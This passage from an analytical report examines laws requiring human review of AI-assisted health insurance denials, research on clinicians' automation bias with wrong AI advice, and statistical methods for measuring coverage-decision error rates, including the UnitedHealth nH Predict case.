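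Even on this reading, the reviewer can satisfy the law with very little work. If she also opens the coverage policy and confirms that it requires chest pain, the refusal rests on the policy as well as the software's finding, so AI is no longer the sole basis. But she still hasn't checked whether the patient had chest pain, the only fact in dispute. If the software missed a page of the record, the patient still loses her scan.

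Iowa adds a safeguard by requiring a qualified reviewer to make the denial. This only helps if regulators decide that clicking "agree" does not count as making the denial.

California and Washington avoid much of the problem by listing what the reviewer has to consider. A reviewer who never looks at the patient's history fails that test, whatever else she reads. Arizona and Utah require independent medical judgment, which is a higher standard in principle but harder to enforce, because a log can show whether a reviewer opened a record but little about whether she judged independently. California's test still has a weakness, since the law sets deadlines for finishing a review but no minimum time for doing one.

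### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar problem with the word "solely". Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on health data, which generally need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

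In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered what happens when one company produces a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

The court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in people's protection, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score whose workings it didn't know.

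The same reasoning could apply to a European health insurer. Suppose a vendor scores requests for treatment and the insurer's staff refuse almost every request with a low score. The vendor may then have made an automated decision, even though a person at the insurer signed each refusal. This reasoning handles the heart scan case better than "not the sole basis" does, because it depends on how much the software influenced the decision rather than on whether the reviewer added something.

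The court did not say how often a company must follow a score before it counts as drawing strongly on it. In SCHUFA's case, the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. It is also less clear how the judgment applies if an insurer produces a score and does not share it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act also requires organizations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. But Article 14 does not generally require a person to decide each case, so a human on the loop can be enough.

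Annex III of the act lists the high-risk uses. Three concern healthcare directly:

- deciding, by or for a public authority, whether people are eligible for essential public services, including healthcare
- assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance
- triaging patients who need emergency care

The list covers a public health fund that uses AI to decide who can have a treatment. It doesn't clearly cover a private insurer that uses AI to review claims, because reviewing a claim is different from pricing a policy. Breaches of the duties for high-risk systems can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Those duties were due to start for Annex III systems in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into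 Force* (2026).

### Why denials and not approvals?

Denying care on medical grounds is the only decision that almost all of these US rules cover. None of them, except possibly Alabama's, clearly requires a person to approve a request. They also don't require anyone to check a fraud flag, a hold on a clinic's payments or a credentialing match that links a surgeon to someone else's sanctions. Texas explicitly exempts fraud detection from its ban. In Europe, the GDPR could protect the surgeon if software alone kept her out of a network, but it would not protect a clinic that is a company, because it covers only individuals.

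There are good reasons to treat denials differently from approvals. A wrongful denial can harm a patient at once, and many patients never appeal. Insurers usually pay for wrongful approvals, so they have a financial reason to look for them, whereas a wrongful denial may save them money. Outside rules are therefore more useful for denials. Human review of approvals would also delay treatment for patients entitled to it. If software approves 900 of every 1,000 requests, checking those approvals at five minutes each would take 75 hours.

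Approvals can also do harm. CMS (2023) describes utilization management as a way to contain costs and protect patients from unnecessary care. The insurer's financial motive is also weaker when someone else pays, such as an employer that hires it only to administer a plan. And some approvals are hard to undo. A Medicare Advantage plan that has approved a service in advance cannot later refuse payment for lack of medical necessity, and it can reopen the approval only for good cause or reliable evidence of fraud. This protects patients from surprise bills, but it can also bind the plan to the software's mistakes.

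Automatic approvals can also be unfair to patients who don't get one. If software approves one request but not a similar one, and a clinician then refuses the second, the insurer has followed the rule even though the software caused the difference.

These objections justify some checks on approvals, but probably not having a clinician review each one. An insurer could find most recurring errors by having clinicians review a random sample of automatic approvals, at a fraction of the cost and without delaying anyone's treatment.

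The exemption for payment holds is harder to defend. A wrongful hold harms a clinic immediately, just as a wrongful denial harms a patient, and the insurer keeps the money in the meantime. If these are good reasons to require human review before a denial, they are also good reasons to require it before a hold, though the reviewer might need to be an investigator instead of a doctor. A fraud flag that only prompts someone to open a file is different because it binds no one until that person acts.

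## How often reviewers catch the system's errors

Laws that require a clinician to review refusals depend on the clinician noticing when the software is wrong. In experiments that gave clinicians wrong AI advice, they still reached the right answer in between a fifth and nine-tenths of cases, depending on their experience, the kind of error and what other information they had.

### Automation bias and justified trust

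Automation bias is accepting a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, with less checking than the case needs. It leads to two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission errors. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a doctor agrees to refuse back surgery because the software found no record of physiotherapy, although the physiotherapist's notes are in the file she has open. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the software did not prompt them, as when a credentialing clerk never looks up a surgeon's licence because no flag appeared. Requiring a clinician to review refusals does not prevent omission errors in the files that the software approves, because nobody opens those files.

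*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) credits a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey with explaining automation bias as a problem of attention. People have limited attention and give less of it to a system that rarely seems to need it.

That can be a sensible way to spend attention. Suppose a check costs $20 of a doctor's time and finds half of the software's errors, and a wrongful refusal costs a patient $2,000. If the software is wrong in 4% of cases like this one, each check prevents $40 of harm on average (0.04 × 0.5 × $2,000), and skipping it is automation bias. If the software is wrong in 0.5% of cases, a check prevents only $5 of harm, so trusting the software is justified. In general, a check is worth making if

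p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check reveals the error, L is the loss from an uncorrected error and c is the cost of the check. The insurer pays c, but in a wrongful refusal the patient bears most of L. An insurer that counts only its own costs will therefore check too little.

A reviewer who agrees with a wrong output may not be biased, since she might have made the same mistake alone. To isolate the effect of the advice, researchers need a comparison, such as the reviewer's own answer before she saw the AI's, or the answers of a group that received sound advice.

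### Trials with wrong advice

A short course on AI does not seem to be enough to protect reviewers from the system's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on large language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

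The averages include the three cases with sound advice, so if the planted errors caused all of the loss, the physicians did about 28 points worse on the three cases that contained them. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial does not show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

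Physicians do resist some wrong advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each, then showed them a language model's answers, with citations, and let them change their own. The researchers planted no errors, so the wrong advice was the model's own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because the physicians corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned only 23 right ones.

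Physicians kept their own answer in 31 (65%) of the 48 cases where they were right at first and the model was wrong. Chanda and colleagues argue that the physicians were not deferring indiscriminately, which would have pushed the figure towards zero. That seems right, but some of the other 17 cases could still be automation bias if a little more checking would have led the physician to keep the right answer.

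Experience helps reviewers catch errors, though two studies differ on how much. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. About half of the estimates were deliberately wrong. In an earlier study summarized in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

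| Readers | Correct with sound advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram study, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammogram study, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammogram study, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Written reports, early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Written reports, advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The residents' figures show how often they chose the right next step, such as a biopsy. It's odd that senior trainees almost ignored the wrong advice while very experienced radiologists followed much of it. The tasks may explain the difference. The residents read written findings, and the wrong risk estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the sound ones, so anyone who understood the findings could see the contradiction. The radiologists judged images, which are more ambiguous, after ten correct suggestions had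 led them to trust the system. There were also only ten residents in each group.

Evidence from real use is scarcer. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation. The other 48 (42%) did not, which gives a rough idea of how often reviewers catch errors in everyday work.

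### What fraud analysts did

Two experiments with professional fraud analysts come closer to compliance work. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three analysts to accept or decline payments that an online retailer's software was unsure about. With only the transaction data, the analysts were right 62% of the time. When they also saw the software's risk score, their accuracy fell to 51%, which is about chance level because half of the payments in the sample were fraudulent. The evidence for this drop was fairly weak (p = 0.08).

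*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with the same analysts but used the real fraud rate, 15%. It also let the analysts refer doubtful payments to a senior colleague, as they would at work. The score raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%, and the average decision time fell from 79 seconds to 51.

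The improvement is less impressive than it looks because it came almost entirely from declining fewer honest payments. The analysts caught about 49% of the fraud both with and without the score. An analyst who approved every payment would have been right 85% of the time while catching no fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues also calculated how much revenue the analysts' mistakes would cost the retailer and found no significant improvement.

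Both experiments had only three participants, who always worked without the score first and with it later, so practice may explain some of the difference. Neither experiment tested what happens to the 82% of payments that scored low enough for the software to approve automatically. Analysts rarely see those payments, so even good analysts would miss most of the fraud among them.

Applying this evidence to claims reviewers, medical coders and credentialing staff requires some guesswork. The physicians in Pakistan had over 12 minutes per case, which a reviewer with a quota may not get. They also had no employer with an interest in the answer, whereas an insurer's reviewer may see only recommendations to refuse and knows that agreeing saves the company money. A reviewer who uses the same software every day may learn where it fails, or may stop looking for errors. Some compliance tasks, such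 as checking a licence number against the licensing board's register, should also be easier than diagnosis. Others require judgement, and two competent doctors can disagree about whether a scan was necessary.

### Why people miss rare errors

People searching for something, such as a weapon in a luggage scan, miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

This is partly because the same clue is less likely to indicate an error when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer notices a date that doesn't match, and such mismatches are ten times as common in files the software got wrong as in files it got right. The recommendation is then 91% likely to be wrong if the software errs in half of all files, but only 17% likely if it errs in 2% of them. A busy reviewer might reasonably reject the recommendation in the first case and let it stand in the second. A reviewer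 who has found no errors in 49 files will also probably search the fiftieth less thoroughly.

Reviewers can also keep their expectations from ordinary work when the error rate changes. In the study by Jesus and colleagues, analysts classified about 77% of payments as legitimate even though half were fraudulent, as one might expect from people used to fraud being uncommon.

In the trials with planted errors, the advice was wrong in 30% to 50% of cases. Software that failed so often would probably not stay in use for long. If errors are much rarer in practice, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them than the physicians and radiologists in the trials did.

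Rare errors also do less damage in total. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. Only 12 of these met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because they may have agreed with some wrong predictions in cases they would have gotten wrong anyway.

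### Time, explanations and who goes first

Time pressure limits how many errors reviewers can catch. If a proper check takes ten minutes and the quota allows five minutes per file, a reviewer can properly check at most half of her files. Unless she can tell which files need checking, she will catch no more than about half of the errors, however skilled she is. She may also skip the wrong files, since people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. In prior authorization, those could be the files of patients with the longest and most complicated records. But faster review does not always catch less. The fraud analysts took about a third less time with the score and caught the same share of the fraud.

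Explanations might help a reviewer find the flaw in a recommendation, but they might also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. In a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. *From model failure to system harm* reports that image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this effect. The fraud analysts did no better when they saw which details had most influenced the score. The explanations slowed them down, and ones that listed random details worked about as well as real ones, but the analysts felt surer of their decisions with the real explanations than with the score alone.

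Written explanations from language models have had mixed results. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. As in the dermatology study, the errors were ones the model had actually made.

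| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked, with reasons | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranked list mirrors how doctors normally reason, which may be why a wrong answer at the top was so persuasive. Step-by-step reasoning seemed to be the best format, but radiologists who saw it followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare answer. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, versus 75% for the bare answer). When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step version had no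 significant advantage.

Citations can mislead in a similar way. In the dermatology study, when the language model was wrong and no citation seemed to support it, physicians who had first answered correctly kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a citation supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23, though these numbers are small. In a coverage review, software might quote a real clause from the insurer's policy next to a recommendation to deny coverage. The reviewer would still have to check whether the clause applies to the patient.

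Warnings about particular cases seem more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with ChatGPT's suggestions. The suggestions for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group saw only the suggestions. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each suggestion, based on ratings by three language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light can't help with an error that all three models share, and a green light might make the physician more confident in the wrong suggestion.

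Reviewers can also record their own view before they see the AI's, so that they can compare the two. This limits the effect of the AI's errors but does not prevent it. The dermatology physicians answered first and still abandoned a third of their right answers when the model's answer was wrong. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points from their first answers when the AI was wrong. Among students, it fell by 9.6 points.

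It is less clear that reviewers do better by answering before they see the AI's answer than after. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI were not automatically better than the AI alone. For an insurer, the main advantage of having the reviewer answer first may be that it leaves evidence of what she would have decided without the software. But she then has to work through every file from scratch, which removes much of the software's time saving.

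### How many errors remain

Suppose an insurer's software makes recommendations on 10,000 files and gets 400 of them wrong. Reviewers catch 40% of the errors, close to the 42% in the deployment that Chen and colleagues cite. They also wrongly overturn 1% of the 9,600 correct recommendations. They fix 160 errors and create 96 new ones, which leaves 336 errors, 64 (16%) fewer than the software made alone. At five minutes per file, the review takes 833 hours, or about 13 hours for each of those 64.

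If e is the software's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers catch and w the share of sound recommendations that they wrongly overturn, review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

Given the figures above, reviewers do more harm than good if they wrongly overturn more than about 1.7% of sound recommendations. This threshold falls as the software improves. The second column of this table shows the same reviewers with better software.

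| | Software wrong on 400 files | Software wrong on 100 files |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that reviewers catch | 160 | 40 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 240 | 60 |
| Sound recommendations wrongly overturned | 96 | 99 |
| Errors after review | 336 | 159 |

With the better software, review raises the number of errors from 100 to 159. In practice, reviewers would probably overturn fewer recommendations once they learned the software was usually right. But the prevalence effect suggests they would also catch a smaller share of its errors, so it's hard to predict whether review would be worth keeping.

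The calculation also assumes that every error the reviewers catch gets fixed. This may be too optimistic if a reviewer rejects a recommendation and sends the file back to the software. Chen and colleagues tested how AI systems respond when someone points out a mistake in a clinical decision. A bare instruction to reconsider fixed 24.8% of the mistakes, while feedback that explained the problem and the right action fixed 73.6%. But new, potentially unsafe decisions followed 30.2% of the detailed corrections and 19.7% of the bare instructions. A reviewer who sends a file back therefore has to review the new answer as carefully as the old one.

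### Does requiring review make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher who studies government algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can legitimize flawed systems. These rules assume that people can notice and correct a system's errors. If people mostly can't, the rule does little to make the system safer, but it gives an organization permission to use the system and an answer to its critics. It may even lead to more bad decisions, because the organization might not have been able to adopt the system without the promise of human review.

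The experiments give this argument considerable support. Gaube and colleagues, who cite a 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI combinations by Vaccaro and colleagues, also conclude that people overseeing AI can easily miss wrong outputs or fail to act on them. They add that oversight can introduce new errors and biases, like the 96 wrongly overturned recommendations in the example.

Imperfect review still removes errors, and people sometimes do much better than the diagnostic trials suggest. In a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, child-welfare screeners, who decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate, overrode risk scores that were wrong. *For the record*, a review of research on AI that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These reviewers may have had an advantage that many claims reviewers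 lack. A screener can compare the score with the report itself, and someone checking a transcript can often compare it with a recording or their memory of the visit. *For the record* still warns that omissions are hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

Green and his critics can both be right because they are making different comparisons. In the example, review reduces the software's errors from 400 to 336, so the insurer should keep its reviewers if it is going to use the software anyway. But suppose people working without the software would have made 300 errors. If regulators allowed the software only because someone would review its output, the review requirement has led to 36 additional errors.

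The right comparison depends on what would happen without the rule. Insurers were automating denials long before most states wrote laws about AI, so they probably would not give up the software if those laws disappeared, which favours the reply. Green's argument is stronger when an insurer cites human review as the reason it should be allowed to automate more, or when reviewers have almost no chance of catching errors. If doctors sign denials as quickly as ProPublica reported for Cigna's PxDx, the catch rate must be close to zero.

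Neither side's argument justifies treating a reviewer's presence as proof that the system is safe. An insurer could be required to show what share of errors its reviewers catch when they use its own software under a normal workload, before it relies on them as a safeguard. The state laws on AI in coverage decisions mostly specify who must review a refusal and what they must consider, but not how many errors the review must catch.

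## How to measure the error rate of an automated review

An insurer has to know how many errors there are before it can show what share of them its reviewers catch. Plaintiffs suing the insurer UnitedHealth allege that one coverage tool has an error rate of 90%, but the evidence for that figure would fit almost any other rate.

### Where the 90% comes from

In November 2023 the estates of two former members sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool made by its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million other patients to predict how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth stops paying for care based on these predictions even though it knows the tool has a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does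 not use nH Predict for coverage determinations. The case was still open in August 2026, when the plaintiffs filed their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

The plaintiffs did not measure the tool's errors. They inferred the rate from what they believe happens on appeal, and the inference needs four premises:

1. UnitedHealth or a federal judge reverses over 90% of the denials that patients appeal.
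2. Every reversed denial was wrong.
3. The denials that patients appeal are wrong as often as the ones they don't appeal.
4. Whenever a denial was wrong, the tool was wrong.

The third premise is the weakest. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of members appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that makes 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody has checked the other 99,800. The share of denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unchecked ones were sound, to 99.98%, if none were.

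The true share depends on who appeals. Suppose patients are k times as likely to appeal a wrong denial as a sound one, and a share R of appeals succeeds. If every appeal reaches the right answer, the share of all denials that are wrong is

R / (R + k × (1 − R))

With R at 90%, the result varies enormously:

| How likely patients are to appeal a wrong denial, compared with a sound one | Share of all denials that are wrong |
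|---|---|
| Half as likely | 95% |
| Equally likely | 90% |
| 10 times as likely | 47% |
| 100 times as likely | 8% |

Wrong denials probably attract more appeals, because a doctor who is sure that a patient needs care has more reason to contest the denial. But the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth counts on patients being too ill to appeal. If the sickest patients have the strongest cases and appeal least, the true share of wrong denials could be above 90%.

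An insurer can't conclude from a low appeal rate that its denials are correct, even if 99.8% of patients accept them. Patients may not appeal because they are ill, don't know they can, or find it easier to pay the bill.

The 0.2% figure is doubtful because the plaintiffs took it from KFF's data on 2021 Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, while the lawsuit is about Medicare Advantage plans. The plaintiffs repeated both figures in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024).

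Appeal decisions can also be wrong. Gene Lokken, one of the two members, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for less than three weeks of his nursing-facility care, then stopped and rejected his appeal. Counting only reversed denials as errors would classify his denial as correct, which his estate disputes.

A wrong denial may be the fault of the reviewer or the coverage policy rather than the tool. nH Predict estimates a length of stay, so its error is the difference between the days it predicts and the days the patient needs. This difference is hard to observe. If the tool predicts 14 days and the insurer stops paying on day 14, the patient may go home that day even if they need more care, which makes the prediction look accurate.

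### Medicare's appeal figures

Medicare Advantage has better data on appeals. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed about 470,000 of these denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed about 380,000. That leaves about 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed.

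Two federal reports give separate figures for care after a hospital stay, based on 19 insurers in June 2024. They are the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) and its companion, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. The last two rows of the table, calculated from the others, give the lowest and highest share of denials that could be wrong if every appeal reached the right answer.

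| | All services, 2024 | Skilled nursing facilities | Rehabilitation facilities | Long-term care hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 7.7% | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Denials appealed | 11.5% | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Appealed denials reversed | 80.7% | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| Lowest possible share wrong | 9% | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| Highest possible share wrong | 98% | 99% | 82% | 77% |

The figures for nursing facilities make the plaintiffs' first premise plausible. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal, and UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. But these were refusals to admit patients, whereas UnitedHealth stopped covering Lokken during his stay.

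A 99.7% reversal rate can overstate how many of those denials were wrong, because the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests another reason for reversals. If an insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there damages the plan's star rating, Medicare's public score for quality. An insurer that expects few appeals may choose to reverse those denials rather than risk a lower rating.

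Reversal rates for rehabilitation denials ranged from 14% to 86% between insurers, and part of that spread may come from how readily each one concedes an appeal. HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) reports that the investigators couldn't tell from the data alone how many denials were inappropriate, but concluded that insurers had initially refused some patients necessary care. A 95% reversal rate is a good reason to read the files for a sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

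### Reading a random sample again

The HHS Office of Inspector General randomly sampled denials from the first week of June 2019 at 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers for its report *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). After it removed ineligible cases, 247 prior authorization denials and 183 payment denials remained. Coding experts checked every file against Medicare's rules and the insurer's billing rules, and physicians also judged medical necessity in 162 of the cases.

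An estimated 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them. Among denied payment requests, the figure was 18%. These error rates cover the insurers' whole process, including staff, policies and software, so they can't be attributed to AI. They are also seven years old. The 2026 reports counted denials and reversals but did not re-review the files. As of 2022, CMS's own audits checked samples of denials but did not calculate an error rate.

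The 2019 sample shows that reversals on appeal can be a misleading measure of the error rate. KFF reports that patients appealed 7.5% of denials that year and that insurers reversed more than 80% of those, about six times the 13% that investigators found to be wrong in the sample. If every reversed denial was wrong and the 13% applied to all insurers, patients must have appealed about 46% of the wrong denials and under 2% of the sound ones. Patients are unlikely to have picked their cases so well, so insurers probably also reversed some denials that had been reasonable given the original file.

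The advantage of a random sample is that its uncertainty can be calculated. If reviewers find a share p of errors in n files, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 13% of 247 files, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. The inspector general's margin was probably a little wider, because investigators took relatively few files from the insurers with the most denials and gave each of those files more weight. The total number of denials hardly affects the margin, so a sample of 247 gives about as precise an estimate for 4 million denials as for 12,000.

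This formula is useless if the reviewers find no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. Suppose an insurer rechecks 300 random denials and all of them are correct. If 1% of its denials were wrong, it would have about a 5% chance of drawing 300 correct ones (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So at 95% confidence, the true error rate could be as high as about 1%. For an insurer that issues 100,000 denials a year, that could mean up to about 1,000 wrongful denials. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a sample with no errors is 3 divided by the number of files, which is about 10% for 30 files and 0.1% for 3,000.

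None of this arithmetic works if the insurer or its vendor picks which files to check.

### Looking at what the system passed

Auditors can't use a sample of denials to estimate wrongful approvals, or a sample of flagged claims to estimate how many bad claims the software missed. To calculate recall, they also need to sample the claims it passed.

Suppose software screens 10,000 claims and flags 500, and investigators find that 300 of those are improper, so precision is 60%. The insurer then checks a random 300 of the 9,500 claims that passed and finds six improper ones, or 2%. That implies about 190 missed claims in total, so recall is about 61% (300 of 490).

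The estimate is rough because six errors in 300 files are compatible with a true error rate from about 0.7% to 4.3%, which puts recall between about 42% and 81%. A small change in the error rate among passed claims has a large effect on recall because there are so many of them. An insurer that wants a useful figure for recall therefore needs a much larger sample of passed claims than of flagged ones, and most of the files its staff read will contain no errors. This is expensive, which may tempt insurers to report only precision.

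Medicare estimates errors among payments it has already made. CMS estimates that 7.3% of all payments in traditional Medicare in 2026, or $34 billion, were improper, according to KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity*. Many of these may be paperwork failures, and the figure does not measure fraud, which depends on what the biller knew.

### Overrides, second readers and planted errors

Insurers can collect some measures more cheaply than a full re-review, but each has a different blind spot.

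| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals on appeal | Types of denial that deserve a closer look | Denials nobody appeals, and all wrongful approvals |
| Override rate | How often reviewers reject recommendations | Whether the reviewers or the software were right |
| Agreement between two reviewers | How consistently reviewers apply the rules | Mistakes that both reviewers make |
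| Expert re-review of a random sample | The error rate, with a margin | Rare errors, unless the sample is large, and facts missing from the file |
| Planted test cases | The share of known errors that reviewers catch | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |

Override rates also depend on how the employer treats disagreement. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege that staff had to keep nursing-facility stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected, and that the company disciplined or fired those who deviated. If so, a low override rate there would reflect the discipline and would not show that the tool was accurate.

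Two reviewers can agree on most files by chance. If each refuses 5% of requests at random, they will agree on 90.5% of files, because both will approve 90.25% and both will refuse 0.25%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If these two reviewers agree on 92% of files, kappa is only 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement.

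Disagreement between reviewers is more informative than agreement. If two reviewers reach opposite answers on 10% of files and each file has one right answer, one of them is wrong on each of those files, so their average error rate is at least 5%. Agreement sets no comparable upper limit, because two reviewers who read the same faulty summary can both be wrong.

Planting known errors measures more directly what share of errors the reviewers catch. Suppose an insurer hides 60 files with known errors among 6,000 ordinary ones, and its reviewers catch 24 of the 60, or 40%. If they also catch 80 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 200 real errors (80 ÷ 0.4), of which they missed about 120. With only 60 planted files, the number of real errors could plausibly be from about 150 to 290.

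This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. They may be easier to find, because they are limited to errors that someone thought of. Planting too many would also make errors more common than usual, and because of the prevalence effect, reviewers would then probably catch a larger share than they do in ordinary work. The insurer should use invented patients or closed cases, so that missing a planted error doesn't deny anyone care.

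### When the experts disagree

To measure errors by re-reviewing cases, someone has to decide what the right answer was in each one. Suppose three doctors independently reread 200 denials. All three think the care was necessary in 10 cases, two of them do in another 20, and only one does in another 30. The insurer's error rate is 5% if a denial counts as wrong only when all three doctors disagree with it, 15% if two are enough, and 30% if one is enough. An insurer and a patient's lawyer would therefore prefer different standards.

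A single doctor's mistakes can inflate the measured error rate, which is a good reason to require more than one. If 2% of denials are wrong, but a doctor also mistakes 5% of the sound ones for wrong, she will report an error rate of about 7%, and most of the denials she reports as wrong will be sound. To address this, the inspector general sent a case to a panel of three physicians whenever the first physician considered the care necessary. The panel had to reach a consensus before the denial could count as wrong.

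If the first physician judged the care unnecessary, a panel reviewed the case only if she wanted to consult colleagues. This protected insurers from overly generous physicians but gave patients much less protection from overly strict ones. Considering only this factor, the 13% estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

Experts who agree on the medicine can also disagree about the rules. One insurer refused a CT scan because its own criteria required an X-ray first. Physicians for the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) found the scan necessary, and Medicare's coverage policy for CT scans had no general requirement to try other tests first. But CMS let insurers add evidence-based criteria that did not contradict Medicare's, and OIG could not determine whether CMS would have allowed this one. A later rule, which applied from 2024, requires plans to follow traditional Medicare's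 criteria and limits when they can add their own. The same refusal might therefore count as sound in 2019 and as an error today.

Error rates are still meaningful because many errors are not matters of opinion. Most of the wrong payment denials in the 2019 sample came from staff mistakes, such as overlooking a document already in the file, or from badly programmed systems. By the insurer's count, one programming mistake may have affected 163 other payments. An insurer can report undisputed errors like these separately from disputed judgements, and choose the standard for the disputed ones before anyone sees the results.

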